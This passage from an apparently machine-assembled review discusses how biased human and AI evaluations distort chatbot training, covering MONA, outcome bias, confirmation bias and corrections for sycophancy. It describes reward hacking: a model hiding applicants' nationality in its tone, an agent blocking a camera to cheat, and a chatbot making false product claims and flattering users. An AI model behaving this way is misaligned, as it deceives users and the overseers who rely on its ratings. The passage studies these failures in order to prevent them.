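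This method still uses a judge of sorts, another language model (Gemini-2.5-Flash) that reads later news and decides whether each event happened. Turtel and colleagues say that because the judge never sees the forecasts, its mistakes "introduce noise" but give the forecaster nothing to manipulate. They are right about manipulation, but the mistakes are noise only if they are random. Suppose that for one kind of event, the judge misses 20% of those that happened because only local newspapers covered them. A forecaster trained on its verdicts will learn to give a 40% probability to events of that kind that have a 50% chance of happening. Turtel and colleagues discard the cases where the judge is unsure, which reduces its errors but also changes which events the forecaster learns from. They acknowledge that the automated process may introduce biases and gaps in coverage.

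The larger limitation for advice is that knowing what happened doesn't establish whether it was good. A shop could train a model to forecast whether a buyer will return a television within 30 days, without anyone rating anything. But a buyer who never hears of the cheaper television won't return the expensive one, so neither the returns data nor the buyer's rating would reflect the missed alternative.

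A better use might be to improve the world model in RLHS. If its forecasts of breakdowns had to match actual breakdowns, the error about warranties wouldn't last long. Evaluators would still have to judge whether the predicted outcomes were good.

### Approval given before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose almost the opposite of hindsight in *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). Their evaluator judges each step by how useful it seems likely to be, without ever seeing what it led to.

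The method is for policies that act over many steps. Suppose a chatbot advises a customer for a month and gets one rating at the end. In the first week it could claim that cheap televisions damage the eyes, and by the fourth the customer might be glad to have paid double for an expensive one. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits that early claim with the final rating, even if nobody notices the connection. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, where an undesired strategy earns high reward only through several steps combined.

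The two methods choose each step to maximise different things:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + the evaluator's approval of this step.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a policy trained with MONA has no incentive, when choosing a step, to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval that the current step receives.

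In one experiment, a language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion, then used the difference to decide. Under MONA, which gave the first step no credit for the later decision, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference.

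Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on a simulated outcome. They passed the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and rewarded the rewriting step according to the resulting decision, but the hidden signals came back. The team presents this as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail and discusses Liang and colleagues' work.

The example is a fair warning about RLHS, which also rewards an output for what a simulated person does with it. But steering someone's decision does harm only if the evaluator overrates the result. In the loan experiment, the reward favoured decisions based on nationality. A shopping chatbot should steer customers to suitable televisions, but it exploits an evaluator's error if it steers them to the overrated warranty.

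MONA has the reverse weakness, because the false 8K claim and flattering answers can both get approved in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy, and suggest combining it with other ways of improving the evaluator's judgment. Hindsight can expose the 8K claim, so it is more useful than MONA for a chatbot that gives one piece of advice.

MONA can also reduce performance. If a plan is good for reasons that the evaluator doesn't understand, the policy won't learn it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and see it as preparation for much more capable ones. They rank the evaluator's own predictions as the safest way of producing approval, simulated outcomes as less safe, and playing out the real outcome as the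 least safe, since that recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA with approval from a trained model. In a small grid game, the agent should push one box into a hole, but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, and MONA with perfect approval never did. With the best learned approval model, the agent didn't cheat either, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so the agent may have needed more training.

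### When the AI shapes the later evaluator

A customer who waits a month to rate a chatbot's advice about a television knows more about the television than one who rates the advice immediately. But the customer may also have spent that month talking to the chatbot. If the chatbot has changed what the customer believes or wants, the customer can give a bad outcome a good rating, and a longer delay gives the chatbot more time to influence the customer.

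People act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Sharma and colleagues found users who adopted, and then acted on, conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. *Position* (2026) describes a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew over days into an all-consuming story. The assistant kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress while their sleep and eating got worse. Someone in that state might well have rated the assistant highly on the third day.

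The theory behind RLHS doesn't account for a chatbot changing what a customer wants. Its definition of utility treats the customer's preferences as fixed, so the chatbot can change only what the customer expects or does. The experiments don't test for changes in preferences either, since each customer had one short conversation about a requirement that the researchers had assigned.

One reply to this objection is that some outcomes are hard to dispute. A chatbot can't make a 4K screen display 8K, though it might persuade the buyer that 4K is just as good. The objection is therefore fairly weak for factual requirements and much stronger for advice about relationships or politics, where the AI may have changed the standard the person uses to judge the result.

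Simulation also limits the problem. An evaluator in RLHS hasn't used the chatbot for a month, so only the one conversation they read can influence their rating. But a remark in that conversation, such as "only premium televisions are worth owning," can still affect how they judge a simulated purchase.

A more thorough answer is to ask someone the AI hasn't advised, before anyone acts, because a customer whose mind the AI has changed is poorly placed to notice the change. If the predicted future shows the customer delighted after paying double, the unadvised evaluator could object that the AI talked the customer into it.

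Seeing the outcome helps an outside evaluator most when the outcome is easy to understand. An outsider can see what is wrong with paying double for the same television. But if a customer has changed careers, friends and religion on an AI's advice, the outsider may not know whether this was an improvement, and may rely on whether the customer seems happy. The rating then depends again on the person the AI influenced, even though someone else gives it.

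People could also decide in advance which influences to accept. A customer might accept measurements and independent reviews as good reasons to change their mind about a television, but not the shop's own chatbot. They could review the list periodically, so that nobody has to judge a distant future all at once. The list would be difficult to enforce, because people form their views partly by talking to others, some of whom will have talked to the chatbot.

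## What knowing the outcome does to the judgment

Knowing how a decision turned out changes how it looks, so even evaluators who have never used a chatbot can misjudge its advice. Suppose the chatbot rightly tells a buyer to skip an overpriced $100 warranty because the television has only a 5% chance of needing a repair, and the television then breaks. An evaluator who knows it broke may rate the advice as bad, although it was sound when the chatbot gave it.

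An evaluator who now thinks the breakdown was likely all along is misjudging the probability, which is called hindsight bias. Even an evaluator who accepts the 5% figure may mark the advice down because the television broke. This is outcome bias, or rating a decision by its result. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) notes that the two can combine and distort a rating more than either would alone.

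### Results that look predictable afterwards

Fischhoff (*Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, 1975) gave people short accounts of historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the chance of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups each read that a different outcome had occurred, then estimated how likely each of the four had been beforehand. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and people who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

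*Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) reviews the later research. The best-supported explanation for the bias is that once people learn an outcome, they automatically rebuild their account of events around the evidence that fits it. Asking them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome doesn't reduce the bias. They also remember forecasting the actual outcome with a higher probability than they did.

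One meta-analysis found that hindsight bias has a small effect on average, and a later one found an effect between small and medium. The bias is stronger after bad results, and there is some evidence that it is stronger after surprising ones. It seems to weaken when the bad result happens to the person judging, probably because people protect themselves by denying that they could have seen it coming. A buyer rating a chatbot's advice can blame the chatbot, so the bias may not weaken in that case.

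Even a small shift in probability can change a yes-or-no verdict. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked one group to judge beforehand whether a city should pay for a drawbridge operator as a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought the risk justified the cost. Another group read that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of them called the city negligent. Instructions meant to counter the bias made no significant difference.

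No participant in this experiment judged the city after a winter without a flood, when going without the operator would have looked like a sensible saving. This gap matters to a developer because a policy trained on hindsight judgments would learn from winters with and without floods, in proportion to how often each occurs.

### Same decision, different result

Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling people the probabilities and varying only the result. In one case, a man with heart trouble could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated this and other medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Across the matched cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

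In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, much as a real evaluator sees only one outcome.

| Who decided to operate | Rating if the operation succeeded | Rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

These gaps are large, at 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the result, so the experiment can't show how much of each gap is undeserved praise and how much is undeserved blame. For this reason, *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, by Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues, includes a version that gives no outcome.

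Believing that results shouldn't count doesn't prevent the bias. In the 1988 experiment, seven of the eight students who were asked said that results shouldn't affect their ratings, but their ratings still showed the bias. In the replication, the 44 people who took this view rated the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. But they were a small minority. On average, participants rated the importance of considering the outcome above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many evaluators may be rating by results on purpose.

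Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, had 112 anaesthesiologists review 21 cases in which a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, with identical care but either a temporary or a permanent injury. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when the change went the other way.

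A more recent experiment, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found a similar effect among 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors. The supervisors read written cases that ended with either a good or a bad outcome, and scored the trainees' diagnostic decisions out of 10, where 5 or less means insufficient performance. The average score was 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones. Most of the supervisors' written feedback was about the trainee's process, so a supervisor who comments on reasoning may still let the outcome affect the score.

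### When a result is fair evidence

Rating by results is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that an evaluator can learn something from a result about what the decision-maker knew. If a shop's chatbot can see product data that the buyer can't, and the television it recommends turns out badly, the buyer has some reason to suspect that the chatbot ignored a warning sign. They add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive evaluators about what they know. A policy trained to get high ratings can behave as if it had such a motive, as the chatbot with the false 8K claim did.

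Their experiments removed this excuse by giving evaluators all the relevant information. In the fourth experiment, they told students that the physician knew no more than the students did and that someone else would operate. They also excluded ratings from anyone who thought the outcome should count. The bias was smaller but still present.

In the fifth experiment, good results made people trust a worse decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that another student was drawing cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was ordinary, and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. In two versions of the story, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense if the first card was black, because that suggested the unknown deck had many black cards, but not if it was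 red.

| Result of both draws | More willing to let the other student decide | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Lost | 3 | 12 | 14 |

The students thus rewarded the player who had ignored the evidence and penalised the one who had used it.

### AI evaluators and imitations of people

Using a language model as the evaluator, as Liang and colleagues did in RLHS, may not avoid these biases. The evidence on outcome bias in models is mixed, and much of it comes from models imitating people.

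*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave a version of the operation problem to 2,058 Americans. People rated the physician's decision higher when the operation succeeded, even though the successful operation was the riskier one. The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini imitate each person, using that person's answers to hundreds of other questions. The imitations all approved of the decision, and their ratings did not differ significantly between success and failure.

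This could mean the model reasons better than people about luck. But the imitations were also far more willing than people to accept a risky vaccine, and Toubia and colleagues suggest the imitations may trust doctors more. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also finds that imitations tend to behave more rationally than the people they copy.

The result doesn't hold for every model. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six other models, and imitations by four of them showed outcome bias. A developer therefore can't assume that an AI evaluator has the bias or that it doesn't. But a model trained to predict real delayed ratings will learn whatever outcome bias those ratings contain.

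AI judges can make a related mistake even when luck plays no part. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge checks only whether the final answer is correct and misses errors in the reasoning. A policy trained on such a judge's judgments could learn bad reasoning that happens to give the right answers on the training questions.

### Blaming the wrong advice

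After a month, a buyer may have followed several pieces of advice and be unsure which one caused the trouble. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem over a shorter period in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analysing how 26 people played a naval game with two AI advisers. Over seven minutes, each player divided five aircraft between attacking an enemy carrier and defending their own. One adviser recommended how many aircraft should attack and the other how many should defend. The players saw a final score, played six games in all, and could change their approach between games.

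The timing of the defence mattered most. Players scored higher when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, but players who kept the same defence often delayed their attack after a bad game, which went against the attack adviser's usual recommendation. They did this much less often after a good game.

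Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong actions and the wrong adviser. If players had rated the advisers in line with these changes, training on the ratings would have altered the attack adviser without correcting the more damaging fault in the defence adviser.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from how people played. They asked players after each game how much they trusted each adviser, but haven't analysed the answers. Their "best" defence is the one that was associated with the highest scores. Every player also got the same kind of delayed feedback, so the experiment can't show how much of the confusion came from the delay and how much from having two advisers in a fast game.

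Misplaced blame would mostly add noise if buyers spread it evenly over everything the chatbot said. In the game, players repeatedly put it on the attack, and more players would only have made that pattern clearer.

### A sure 50 or a gamble

Outcome bias is unfair to a physician whose patient dies against the odds. It can affect training quite differently, because a policy learns from many cases and luck varies between them. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that scoring AI decisions by their results "measures the wrong thing", except under strong assumptions. That is a good objection to grading a single decision by its result, but an average over many results can still show which advice is better.

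Suppose the chatbot can recommend a sure gain of 50 or a gamble with an even chance of 120 or 0. The gamble's mean result is 60. If evaluators' ratings rise in a straight line with the result, so that

rating = a + k × result, with k above zero,

then the sure option gets a + 50k every time and the gamble averages a + 60k. Any single rating of the gamble says more about luck than about the advice, but the luck cancels and the policy learns to recommend the gamble. The price is more data. Results of the gamble have a standard deviation of 60, so it takes 144 of them to estimate their mean with a standard error of 5.

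Now suppose evaluators judge each result as a gain or loss relative to the 50 the customer could have had for certain, and weigh losses twice as heavily as gains.

| Result | Compared with 50 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option pays 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble pays 120 | +70 | +70 |
| Gamble pays 0 | −50 | −100 |

The gamble's average rating is (70 − 100)/2, or −15, so the policy learns to avoid it. Collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of −15 more precise. With these payoffs, the policy becomes too cautious whenever evaluators weigh losses more than 1.4 times as heavily as gains.

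The term "too cautious" applies only if the developer's stated aim is the highest mean result. A customer who needs the 50 for rent may be right to refuse the gamble, and for that customer the extra weight on losses is part of the true utility. The mean is a better aim when the stakes are small and the choice recurs. Someone who took this gamble 100 times would end up with 6,000 on average, compared with 5,000 from the sure option, and would have less than a 5% chance of ending up with under 5,000.

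Baron and Hershey's third experiment used a similar choice, between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated the decision from −30 to 30, knowing what both options would have paid:

| Choice | Gamble wins (80%) | Gamble loses (20%) | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 | 4.7 |
| Takes the sure $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 10.5 |

The last column, which isn't in the original paper, has the figure that matters for training. A policy that maximised these ratings would recommend the sure $200, although the gamble is worth $240 on average. Outcome bias explains only part of this preference. The students also seem to have liked certainty for its own sake, because they rated the sure option higher even when the gamble would have won.

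Asking for comparisons instead of ratings introduces another problem, because a comparison doesn't record how much better one outcome was. If an evaluator always prefers whichever advice turned out better, the gamble between 120 and 0 beats the sure 50 half the time, and a reward model scores the two equally. If the chance of winning drops to 45%, the gamble still has the higher mean, 54, because its wins are larger than its losses. But it now wins only 45% of comparisons, so the usual preference formula scores it 0.2 units lower than the sure option, even though the evaluator has read every result correctly. RLHS also trains on comparisons, so accurate simulations of risky choices wouldn't remove this error.

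Hindsight bias would average out only if it distorted ratings equally in both directions. That seems unlikely, given that the bias is stronger after bad results. Suppose evaluators rate sound but slightly risky advice correctly when it works out, and call it reckless when it doesn't. The advice's average rating will then be too low, and the policy will learn to give safer advice than it should.

How much too low depends on which cases reach the evaluators. In Aiyer and colleagues' heart case, if evaluators saw successes and failures as often as they really occur, the physician's decision would average

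0.92 × 1.81 + 0.08 × 0.45 ≈ 1.70,

only 0.11 below the rating after a success. If they reviewed only cases in which the patient died, the average would be 0.45. A shop that asks for late ratings mainly from customers who complain has the same problem, and its ratings will make risky advice look much worse than it is.

### Options nobody took

An evaluator normally sees only the result of the option the customer took and has to guess how the others would have turned out. The customer with the overpriced dishwasher, for example, never saw the cheaper one. In Baron and Hershey's gambles, the students learned what the other option would have paid, and they rated the sure $200 higher when the gamble would have lost. This effect also comes from luck and can average out over many cases, but only if evaluators see the result of the alternative.

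The people who take an option may also differ from those who don't. Suppose the chatbot suggests that customers fix a faulty television themselves. One customer in five is good with tools, and 90% of these succeed. Only 30% of the others would succeed, but they call a technician instead of trying. Every result that evaluators see comes from the skilled customers, so the repair seems to work 90% of the time. If everyone tried it, the success rate would be

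0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%.

If the transcript doesn't show which customers are good with tools, a reward model will overrate the suggestion for most customers. Training may then make the chatbot recommend it more strongly, until the less skilled customers try it and fail. New ratings would reveal the mistake if the developer keeps collecting them.

Excess caution is harder to correct than overrating an option, because customers try an overrated option and its results show the error. Once a policy has learned to avoid the gamble with a mean of 60, customers stop taking it and no new results come in. The policy could go on recommending the sure 50 indefinitely, with satisfied customers and no evidence that anything is wrong.

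### Harms after the rating date

A delayed judgment also misses whatever happens after it. Suppose a refurbished television costs $100 less than a new one but has a 40% chance of needing a $400 repair in its second year. Compared with the new one, it is worth

100 − 0.4 × 400 = −$60

on average. After a month, every buyer has saved $100 and none has paid for a repair. The ratings favour the refurbished television, and a thousand more ratings at one month would favour it just as much.

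Optimisation makes this worse. Among options with the same true value, the highest ratings go to those whose benefits come before the rating date and whose drawbacks come after it. A policy that can find such options will increasingly recommend them, even if neither it nor anyone at the shop is trying to hide the drawbacks.

Waiting two years would let a buyer's rating account for the repairs, but it would also add noise from unrelated events, such as a move to a smaller flat, a change in income or a new streaming service. If these events add the same independent variance each month, a rating after 24 months contains 24 times as much of that variance as a rating after one month. The developer would need 24 times as many ratings to reduce the noise in their average to the same level, and the first ratings would arrive two years after the advice.

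## Finding and reducing errors that evaluators share

More ratings of the same chat show how much evaluators vary, but not whether they all share a bias. To measure a shared bias, a developer has to compare the ratings with something else, such as a known answer or the judgment of someone who had more time or different information.

### Known answers and random audits

The easiest check is to mix a few chats with known flaws among the real ones. The shop could write a chat in which the assistant recommends a $900 television without mentioning an equivalent one at $450, and see how evaluators rate it. This tests only the flaws that somebody thought to plant, and evaluators may rate a planted chat differently if it looks artificial.

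Harder judgments need other sources of known answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two for studying how well people and AI systems judge research. One is to give non-experts a task that an expert can judge easily, and use the expert's verdict as the answer. The other is to use research problems that people solved after the AI's training data ends, so the AI can't have memorised the solutions. Neither helps with mistakes that the experts also make.

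In a random audit, the developer draws a random sample of real chats and pays experts to spend several hours on each one. If the gap between the ordinary rating and the expert's verdict has a standard deviation of 2 points, auditing 100 chats gives an estimate of the average gap with a standard error of 2/√100, or 0.2 points. The developer should also compare the gaps for different kinds of advice, since overrated confident answers and underrated hedged ones can cancel out in the average.

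The sample has to be random because a non-random one can hide the bias, as it might have when Bridgewater's experts re-judged only the labels that a model disagreed with. But a random sample can also miss rare mistakes. If evaluators badly overrate 2% of chats, a random sample of 100 contains two of them on average, but has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of containing none. Training can then make such chats much more common. The developer therefore needs to repeat the audit on the new policy's outputs, and to do extra audits of the highest-scoring ones, which are more likely to be overrated.

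Experts make random errors too, and these can look like bias in the evaluators. Suppose the evaluators' shared error has a variance of 4 and the expert's error has a variance of 3. If the two errors are independent, their difference has a variance of 7. Because the developer compares every evaluator with the same expert, the evaluators' shared error will appear to have a variance of 7 instead of 4.

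Afrin and Shihab correct for this with a second reference. Let e be the evaluators' shared error and η₁ and η₂ the errors of two experts, all averaging zero. Multiplying the two gaps gives

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂.

If the three errors are independent, the last three terms average to zero, leaving the correct variance of 4. But if both experts are also unaware of the cheaper television, their errors contain the same mistake as e. That mistake cancels out of both gaps, so the developer would underestimate the shared error.

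The correction worked in simulations with independent errors, but real references were less suitable. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that might serve as references. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

They also tried to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the error variance for maths problems, using 80 pairs of answers. The estimate was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, which made the limit useless. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 expert-audited pairs.

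### Showing the outcome to some evaluators

A developer can measure how knowing the outcome affects ratings by randomly assigning evaluators to see it or not. Comparing only these two groups would combine two effects, because an outcome can both reveal a relevant fact and create outcome bias. A better design adds a third group that learns the relevant fact but not the outcome.

Take the chat that correctly advised a buyer to skip a $100 warranty, because the television had only a 5% chance of needing a repair. Suppose four randomly chosen groups gave these ratings out of 10:

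| What the evaluators know | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Only the chat | 6.0 |
| The chat and the 5% figure | 7.0 |
| The chat, the 5% figure, and that the television didn't break | 7.2 |
| The chat, the 5% figure, and that the television broke | 4.0 |

Learning the 5% figure raised the rating by 1 point, which is a legitimate use of new information. The 3.2-point gap between the last two groups comes from luck. How much this gap distorts the average depends on how often evaluators see each outcome, as in the heart case.

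This design measures how information changes ratings, not how far the ratings are from the truth. If all four groups prefer confident answers, that shared preference raises every number in the table.

Hiding the outcome stops it from influencing the rating, but an evaluator who learns nothing about what happened will still believe the false 8K claim. The shop could reveal facts that were already true when the chatbot gave its advice, such as the television's resolution, and hide later results that depended on luck. This is fairly easy with televisions but much harder with career advice, since the result may be the only evidence of whether the person was suited to the job.

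Warning evaluators is easier, but warnings did little to reduce hindsight bias in the research described earlier. People who check an AI's answers may also need more than a warning that some are wrong.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can catch an AI's mistakes when they know it is usually right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An extended version of the paper (2025) describes the two experiments in detail.

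The first experiment had 192 online participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered once alone and again after talking to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that got exactly three of each person's four questions right when asked directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, because earlier research suggested that considering the alternative reduces confirmation bias.

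Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation. Afterwards, those who had only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, and those who had also read both arguments were right 73% of the time. Accepting the model's answer every time would have been right 75% of the time.

People had some ability to spot the model's mistakes. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, but the shift would take someone from 50% confidence to only 69%, compared with 82% when the model was right. Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison in advance and found no significant benefit overall.

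They also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the person caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. A model whose false answers were consistent with each other would be harder to catch this way.

The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. A separate group of ten did the research without AI help.

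| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| AI's answer and research suggestions | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI help | 73% | 12 points |

The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so 20 minutes of research per question didn't make people more accurate than accepting every answer. The research also made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the later part of the experiment, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The suggestions may have failed partly because they weren't very good. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert.

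Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias. They argue that people took support for any part of the AI's explanation as support for its conclusion. That fits the results, but the online evidence on some questions may have been misleading. Checking whether the unassisted group got the same questions wrong would help to separate the two explanations.

The last column of the table shows that people who saw the AI's answers had much more similar scores than people who worked alone, as one would expect if they mostly deferred to the same source. Evaluators who defer to one AI will share its mistakes, and hiring more of them won't correct them. Two of the ten unassisted people beat all 106 others, with scores of 90% and 88%, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people is a small group, though, and their average was no better.

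An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, as people working with a model did better than the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data on factual questions and found that correct answers followed shorter conversations, with an average of 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6 for wrong answers. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the reanalysis doesn't establish that people did this. If they did, the benefit of working together will shrink as models come to know everything their evaluators know.

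The experiments tested only simple forms of assistance, and Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods. The results are still a reason to worry about judgments that rely on long deliberation. For example, a buyer who spends a month reading about a television that a chatbot recommended could become more attached to a bad choice.

### What disagreement in a panel reveals

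Disagreement reflects only the evaluators' personal errors, while averaging leaves their shared error in place. Measured as the average squared distance of the ratings from the panel's mean, the expected disagreement among J evaluators is (J − 1)/J times the variance of their personal errors. Two invented panels of five show how misleading it can be:

| | Variance of shared error | Variance of personal errors | Disagreement | Variance of the average error |
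|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Panel B | 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Panel A's average has more than four times the error variance, even though the panel looks far more reliable. A developer who sends only disputed cases to experts will mostly find individual evaluators' mistakes and leave shared ones uncorrected.

Panels are still worth having. Afrin and Shihab used reward models to pick from up to 32 answers to each maths problem. Choosing by the average of five models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single model, and overstated the chosen answer's quality less. More complicated rules, including one that penalised answers the models disagreed about, were no better than the plain average at finding correct answers. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so there were few correct answers to find, and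 the results might differ with a stronger model.

### Penalising agreement

If a developer knows what the shared bias is, it can subtract the bias from the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out how much to subtract for sycophancy. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr̂) over the starting policy's agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers, where r̂ is the reward and β the optimisation pressure. For users with a false belief, the penalty on agreement is

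penalty = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative.

In the earlier example, where every agreeing answer scored 0.41 higher than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.41. The policy then still agrees 20% of the time, as it did before training. Without the penalty, strong pressure would raise that rate to 94%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that don't increase agreement.

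The right penalty can depend on the pressure, β. In the example where a few excellent corrections had very high scores, the right penalty is about 0.40 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 1, where training reduces agreement even without a penalty. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single average penalty, which controls agreement across the whole set of prompts but not on each one.

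To use the penalty, a developer needs a way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a chatbot endorses a belief by leaving out the evidence against it. A chatbot trained with the penalty can learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know that the user's belief is false, because penalizing agreement with true beliefs would teach the chatbot to contradict people who are right.

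The larger limitation is that someone has to identify the bias first. A penalty on agreement doesn't correct a preference for confident answers, or buyers' failure to notice that a television is overpriced. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their version of the penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

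### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Another approach is to work out why an evaluator gave a rating. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the usual preference formula for how well each person's choice is likely to reflect what they value. In a test where people were likely to give unreliable feedback, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. The method needs a good estimate of when people are unreliable, much as loss correction needs the error rates.

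In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré go further and model what the evaluator believed about each output. They assume that evaluators have the right values but may be wrong about the facts:

rating = sum over features of (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present × its value)
true value = sum over features of (how strongly the feature is really present × its value).

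A developer who knows the beliefs can use the ratings to solve for the values, then apply those values to the real features. Suppose three chats all recommend a television with the right resolution, and buyers care only about resolution and overpricing:

| Chat | Overpriced? | Buyer's belief | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Fairly priced | 5 |
| B | Yes | Overpriced | 2 |
| C | Yes | Fairly priced | 5 |

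Chat A shows that the right resolution is worth 5, and chat B that overpricing is worth −3. Chat C is therefore worth 2, although the buyer gave it a 5. Without information about which buyers had noticed the price, an ordinary reward model would score overpriced chats at 3.5, the average of the ratings for B and C.

The calculation depends on chat B. If no buyer noticed an overpriced television, the ratings would fit any value for overpricing, including a positive one. Lang and Forré give the example of a reviewer who misses a security flaw in a piece of code, which leaves the ratings compatible with a reward function that favours security flaws. Adding one piece of code in which the reviewer spots the flaw is enough to recover the right values.

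A developer will rarely know exactly what evaluators believed. Lang and Forré prove that an imperfect model of their beliefs can be enough if it covers the true model, meaning that whatever the evaluator's values are, the developer's model can reproduce both the ratings and the true values of all outputs. If the ratings also leave no ambiguity about those true values, any solution that fits the ratings is correct.

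Coverage is hard to check. If the developer's model leaves out price, chats A and B will expose the omission, because they got different ratings even though the model represents them identically. But if every buyer misses the overpricing, a model without price fits the ratings perfectly. Lang and Forré propose building the belief model from a large AI model, whose internal features may include the ones people care about. That might work for known concepts like price, but the developer would still need to predict which buyers had noticed the price. If the developer wrongly assumes that a buyer who didn't mind a high price had missed it, the correction will override the buyer's preference.

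The theory also assumes that ratings contain no random error, so with real evaluators the developer would need many more than three chats.

### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

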